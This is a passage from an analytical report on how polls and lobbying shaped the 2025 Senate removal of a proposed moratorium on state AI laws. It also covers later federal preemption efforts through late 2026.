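| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | 1,800 registered voters | Let states address "local needs", or prohibit state laws to avoid a "patchwork" | Let states 57%, prohibit 24%, not sure 18% | Not in the toplines |
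| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Who should "take the lead on regulating" AI | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% | Federal 48%, states 15%, not sure 37% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Let states regulate, bar them, or let them regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation" | Until Congress acts 50%, let states 20%, bar 16%, not sure 14% | Until Congress acts 47%, let states 20%, bar 20%, not sure 13% |

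When pollsters asked voters to choose between federal and state leadership, more chose the federal government, whether or not "not sure" was an option. The size of that lead depended heavily on the wording.

Opposition to blocking the states was less secure than the advocacy groups suggested. On November 26, 2025, YouGov asked 14,928 adults the question in *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025), which didn't mention ten years or a spending bill. If the answers follow YouGov's usual order, from strong support to "not sure", they were 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%, or 34% in support and 36% opposed. Strong support was about the same, at 13%, when YouGov repeated the question in April in *AI poll results* (2026).

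Yet in May 2025 YouGov had found 56% opposed to a ten-year ban and 18% in favor. The ban's length, and later the attempt to attach preemption to a military bill, may have put people off, but they hardly seem enough to explain so large a difference. At the least, the later result is a reason not to treat "3 to 1" as the public's settled view of preemption.

Republicans' preference for federal leadership is better supported than their opposition to blocking state laws. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported in May that Trump voters wanted the federal government rather than the states to set AI rules by 59% to 24%, a wider gap than the 51% to 27% among Harris voters. More Republicans or Trump voters opposed a plain block on state laws than supported it in each poll that reported their answers separately, but opponents were not always a majority. The Institute for Family Studies claimed that "majorities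 across parties" rejected preemption in November, but only 43% of Trump voters did. It remains unclear whether Republicans would let states go beyond a federal law.

People could prefer federal rules without wanting fewer rules. In POLITICO's poll, only 13% of Trump voters thought the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, 53% of Republicans in the spring and 58% that summer said the government had done too little to regulate it.

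## How opponents used the polls, and why the Senate removed the ban

Common Sense Media published Echelon's poll results on May 29, a week after the House vote, and addressed them to the Senate. In the announcement, the group's founder, James Steyer, argued that the moratorium was not a budget matter and that it blocked state rules without supplying federal ones. He also used the poll as an argument, saying that "the American people hate it". According to Common Sense Media, Steyer and the group's coalition partners had already made the first two arguments on May 21.

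Common Sense Media seems to have aimed its poll at Republican senators. Its announcement gave separate figures for Republicans on four questions and none for Democrats. It also quoted Echelon's Kristen Soltis Anderson, who said voters did not want Washington to "tell states what they can and can't do". But the group did not explain in the announcement why it had hired a Republican pollster, and there is no direct evidence that the choice swayed any senator.

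### Where the figures went

Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen organized a petition against the moratorium. Axios reported that it had more than 25,000 signatures by June 4. By June 17 it had over 60,000, and Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports had joined the effort. Common Sense Media cited Echelon's poll when it announced the new total. The petition showed that some people cared enough to sign, and the poll complemented it by estimating how many others agreed with them. It is impossible to say how much the poll contributed to the petition's growth, because the poll was already public at the first count and more groups were collecting signatures by the second.

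News coverage of the polls was modest. Mahoning Matters, a local news site in Ohio, reported Echelon's results in detail. Axios ended its petition story by saying that polling showed Americans were worried about too little regulation of AI, but it didn't name a poll.

The Institute for Family Studies published its own poll on June 25, six days before the vote. Michael Toscano and Grant Bailey concluded that voters were asking lawmakers "to not forget or sacrifice them".

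Opponents then largely stopped citing the polls. On June 30 a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) sent Senate leaders a long letter against the moratorium. Both poll sponsors signed it, but it cited no poll. Senator Cantwell's side of the Commerce Committee also published collections of quotations from opponents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers, among others, but none of the passages mentioned polls.

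An earlier collection, the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, quoted the Institute for Family Studies on state laws against pornographic deepfakes. The institute's article announcing its poll contains nearly the same words. If Cantwell's staff took the passage from that article, they had the "3-to-1" figure available and chose the argument about deepfakes instead.

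No senator cited a poll in the debate directly before the vote. Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke, and the Congressional Record (2025) contains their full remarks. Senators normally cited polls in such speeches. Just before Cruz and Blackburn spoke, Bernie Sanders of Vermont had argued for a Medicare amendment by saying that "poll after poll" showed more than 80% support.

### Pressure from Republicans in the states

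Opposition grew mainly after the House passed the bill, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Much of it came from people whose laws the moratorium would have blocked. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that a group of 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove the moratorium. Forty attorneys general also objected, as did 17 Republican governors, a majority of the party's total. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors.

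A Republican senator could dismiss a national poll paid for by an advocacy group more easily than a letter from their own state's governor. Cruz also received a letter from Angela Paxton, a Republican in the Texas Senate, who urged him and John Cornyn, the state's other US senator, to drop the provision.

Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

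Opponents also warned that the broadband condition, which Cruz had added to satisfy the Byrd rule, could cost states their share of the whole $42 billion program. Axios wrote that tying the moratorium to the grants had "backfired".

Supporters also lobbied. The American Innovators Network, a pro-technology group, contacted Senate offices and reached the public with targeted emails, calls and texts, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly backed the moratorium.

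### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed the moratorium since the Senate began debating the bill, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Her state, Tennessee, had its own law to protect, the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Nashville's music industry had championed the act. On June 18, Blackburn and Cantwell held an online discussion of the moratorium's dangers with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

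On the night of Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz nevertheless released a compromise. It shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and let states that took the new money keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's voice. The compromise dropped the House text's requirement that such laws also facilitate the use of AI, but it protected them only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

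Opponents criticized that phrase the next day. The coalition of over 130 organizations wrote that states had passed many of these laws in response to AI, so the laws "burden AI systems by design" and would not qualify. They said the ELVIS Act would probably fail the test, and that technology companies could use the test to challenge almost any state law in court.

The coalition may have overstated the first point, because a judge could have found that a burden was justified and so not "undue". It would have been harder to argue that the burden of a law aimed at AI was not "disproportionate". The coalition's prediction of lawsuits was better founded, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also expected them.

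The coalition also objected that many states would turn down their share of the $500 million, which would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. If so, the compromise would have endangered far fewer laws than the rest of the letter implied. States that did take the money would have faced a greater risk, because they could still lose their older broadband grants if they broke the pause.

### Blackburn's withdrawal

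On Monday morning, many people following the bill thought the moratorium would pass. The AI newsletter Transformer said that day that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight", but took this back within the week in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, reconstructs the day. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, phoned Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular online show, *War Room*. Davis said the compromise was worse than the original and asked for the first hour of the show to attack it. He urged viewers to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty", and later claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also phoned Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she abandoned the deal.

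Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on the show that Blackburn had done so. She confirmed it at 8 p.m., calling Cruz's provision "not acceptable", and an hour later filed an amendment to delete the moratorium, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts had filed a similar amendment earlier that day, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

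By Nguyen's count, Blackburn and two other Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky, brought the opposition to 50 votes, which was not enough to pass an amendment. The same night, an amendment on private school scholarships failed on a 50-50 tie. Then a fourth Republican, Susan Collins of Maine, signed on to Blackburn's amendment, giving it a likely majority.

Cruz still hoped for Trump's support. He said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and supporters expected a public endorsement that could have kept Republicans from defecting. But Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) reported that Trump's advisers were divided over the moratorium. Davis was telling the White House to stay out of it, and Trump made no statement.

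After 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz withdrew the compromise and blamed "outside interests". He named China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but not the Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed him. Cruz said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested deleting the moratorium by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and the Senate approved her amendment 99 to 1.

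### Why 99 votes overstate the opposition

By the time of the vote, the moratorium had no chance of surviving. The compromise had fallen through, so senators could only keep or delete the earlier ten-year version. Its author, Ted Cruz, had stopped defending it and voted to delete it. Senators who liked the idea had nothing to gain from voting to keep it, and doing so would have given opponents a vote to criticize.

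Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" if the vote had been held a few hours earlier. He had an interest in saying so, but Nguyen also found that it seemed to have enough votes on Monday morning. The count that evening is a better measure of real opposition. It included all 47 members of the Democratic caucus and at least four Republicans, just over half the Senate.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against deleting the moratorium, but this is probably weak evidence that he supported it. He opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced his retirement. The commentary *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* says he was voting against every amendment on principle. The Congressional Record is consistent with this, since Tillis also voted no on at least ten other proposals in that session. However, nine of them came from Democrats, and nearly every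 Republican opposed those. The tenth was a Republican amendment to end tax credits for wind and solar power.

### How much the polls mattered

The timing suggests that the polls did not cause the final reversal. Both were already public when Blackburn agreed to the compromise on June 29, and no new poll appeared before she abandoned it the next day. In between, opponents read the text and Bannon's audience began calling. On the Senate floor, Blackburn cited "problems with the language" and Congress's failure to pass its own laws on online privacy and deepfakes, issues on which states had acted.

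Echelon's poll could have influenced senators more than the institute's, because Common Sense Media released it earlier, before Cruz's committee had published its version of the moratorium. Opponents could cite a national figure, and a lead among Republicans, while senators were still taking positions. By the time the institute's poll came out, Blackburn had been campaigning against the moratorium for weeks.

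Axios, the Associated Press and Nguyen credited others with the ban's removal, and their accounts did not mention a poll. Axios named governors, state legislators, attorneys general, conservative commentators, religious groups, unions and more than 100 advocacy groups. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) described a long campaign by conservatives that had worn down support. It quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, as saying that Republicans' hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor". Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible.

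Bannon and Davis had good reason to exaggerate their part, and a spokesperson for Blackburn denied that Bannon had persuaded her. But Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, said that events had gone much as the two men described. Their account mostly explains the last day. The weeks of objections from state officials better explain why changing so few Republican votes was enough to defeat a measure that the White House and congressional leaders supported.

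Even Steyer mentioned the poll only in passing after the vote, when he thanked senators, attorneys general, state lawmakers and parents. He also overstated one of Echelon's results. He said nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted states and the federal government to keep technology "both cutting-edge and safe" (Common Sense Media, 2025), but Echelon had found that 73% of voters wanted both levels of government to regulate AI.

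Senators may still have taken the polls into account without saying so. Cruz's remark that many colleagues would rather not vote suggests they thought publicly supporting the moratorium would hurt them politically. They may have been worried about voters in general, whose views the polls measured, or about the activists phoning their offices. The activists probably worried most Republicans more, since they vote in primaries and had shown they were following the issue.

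### Preemption after the vote

Trump signed the budget bill on July 4, 2025, without the moratorium, but its supporters kept trying. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put preemption into the annual defense bill. The Institute for Family Studies responded with another YouGov poll, which it announced in *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025). In its article on the results, the institute asked why Congress and the White House kept pursuing an idea they already knew was unpopular. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, but the poll's effect is unclear because Republicans such as Hawley were also fighting preemption. Scalise said that leaders were "looking at other places" for it, according to The Washington Stand. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to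 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of their broadband money.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that broadly preempts state AI laws. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill itself would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits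 and incident reporting. Opponents had the two sponsors' districts polled in May, but Trahan did not call for a federal floor until November 19. By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which is a likelier reason for the change than the polls. Trump could still veto any bill Democrats pass next year (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).
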